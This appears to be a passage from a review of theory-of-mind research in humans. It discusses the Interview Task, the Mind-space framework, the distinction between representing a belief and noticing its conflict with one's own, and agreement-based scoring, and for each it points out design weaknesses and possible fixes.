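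In *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds in mental state inference* (2022), Long, Cuve and colleagues filmed eight people in practice job interviews, each once as interviewer and once as candidate. Halfway through and at the end, each person privately answered questions, such as how well they thought they had done, on a slider from 0 to 100. Later, 55 participants watched four interviews and used the same sliders to guess those answers. If a candidate rated her own performance at 40 and a participant guessed that she had said 65, the participant's error was 25.

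Participants also judged each person's personality, because the task was meant to test the Mind-space framework, which holds that people infer someone's mental state from the situation and the kind of mind that person has. The framework also proposes that people represent minds as positions in a space whose dimensions are traits such as extraversion or memory. For example, if a dark bedroom suddenly turns cold, a superstitious person may think there is a ghost, while a sceptic may think a window has blown open. An observer who has mistaken the sceptic for a superstitious person will misjudge what the sceptic is thinking.

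The results were consistent with this. Participants who misjudged someone's traits also tended to misjudge what that person was thinking. On average, overestimating a trait by one point on a five-point scale went with overestimating a mental state by only 0.9 points out of 100. But this average is misleading, because misjudging traits can raise some mental-state estimates and lower others. A participant who thinks a candidate very emotional may overestimate how nervous she thinks she seemed and underestimate her confidence of getting the job. When Long and colleagues randomly shuffled the trait labels, their model explained the errors much less well. This doesn't show which judgement came first, because a participant might decide that a candidate is emotional after concluding that she feels nervous.

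The Interview Task's answer key is easier to defend than a scripted film's, although candidates may misreport their own thoughts. But the task does not meet the non-merging criterion, because a participant who thinks an interview went well can assume that the candidate thinks so too, and will often be right. Researchers could fix this by also asking participants for their own opinion of the interview, then checking whether they can tell when the candidate's opinion differs. A participant might also score well by giving a typical answer for every candidate, so researchers should compare participants' scores with the score that strategy would produce.

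General reasoning also plays a large part. *Theoretical limitations on mindreading measures* (Conway, Long and colleagues, 2024) divides theory of mind into general cognitive ability and relevant social knowledge. Expecting an introvert to dislike a party takes much the same reasoning as predicting a football result from players' statistics. This is not submentalising, because the conclusion is about what the introvert feels. But a low score could come from poor reasoning or from unfamiliarity with people like those in the film, and the score alone cannot show which.

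### Representing a belief and noticing a conflict

A drawback of requiring the correct answer to differ from the participant's own view is that participants must both represent another person's belief and deal with its conflict with their own. Deschrijver and Palmer (2020), in *Reframing Social Cognition*, argue that researchers have confused the two. They call the first representational mentalising and the second relational mentalising.

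Tasks that compare a false belief with a true one have the same design as some experiments on movement. In those experiments, people have trouble lifting an index finger while watching someone else lift a middle finger. Researchers compare this with a condition in which both people lift the same finger, and they attribute the difference to conflict. They do not take it as a measure of whether participants represent the other person's movement, because they assume that participants do so in both conditions.

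| Condition | Does someone else have a belief about the object? | Does it conflict with the participant's? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is there | No | No |
| Someone has a true belief | Yes | No |
| Someone has a false belief | Yes | Yes |

On this view, the difference between the last two rows measures conflict, and researchers who want to study representation should compare the first two. A child who says that Mia will look in the green box may know what she believes but be unable to ignore where the rabbit really is. Deschrijver and Palmer suggest that autistic people who fail such tasks may likewise represent other people's beliefs and have trouble only when those beliefs differ from their own. Deschrijver's *Relational mentalizing after any representation* extends the argument to young children and other primates, who tend to fail tasks about belief but pass tasks about knowledge.

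The distinction gives researchers a useful way to investigate why people fail. But it depends on whether people represent a belief that they share, which Deschrijver and Palmer acknowledge is an open question. Participants can answer a true-belief question from their own knowledge, so comparing that condition with an empty room might show only the effect of having a person there. The conflict also need not involve minds, since a map that shows the rabbit in the wrong box conflicts with what the child knows too. Researchers would need to compare a mistaken person with an inaccurate map to show that people monitor mental conflict in particular.

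### Agreement as the standard

Apperly, Devine and Butterfill question whether accuracy is the right standard for mentalising. A mentaliser never has enough evidence to rule out every other belief a person might hold, and people are too inconsistent for logic to settle which one they do hold. They therefore propose that good mentalising means attributing mental states that other people, including the person concerned, would recognise as plausible and appropriate. People learn to do this through years of conversation, much as they learn what a group finds funny or rude.

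This could explain why adults differ even though almost all of them understand belief. Apperly and colleagues describe a test by Lee and others (2025) that uses nine stories. Young adults from varied backgrounds helped write the stories from their own lives, and each author decided the correct answers for their own story. Among 2,612 adolescents and adults, a single underlying ability accounted for performance on all nine. People did better on stories by authors who resembled them in background and in traits associated with autism and similar conditions, but this resemblance mattered least for the best performers.

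Apperly and colleagues expect children's later social ability to depend more on how many situations they can apply one concept in, such as false belief, than on how many concepts they have. Researchers could test this by giving young children several kinds of false-belief story, as well as tasks about desire, knowledge and emotion, and tracking their social ability for some years.

The new test is clearly more reliable, and it measures differences between groups instead of treating them as error. But all nine items are stories, so the single ability could partly be skill at following stories. Scoring by agreement also lets participants do well by knowing what people usually say about a situation, without noticing anything about the person in it. Researchers could separate this knowledge from attention to the person by choosing cases in which the person's own report differs from what most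 observers would guess. A participant who gave the usual answer would then be wrong, while one who had paid attention to the person might be right.
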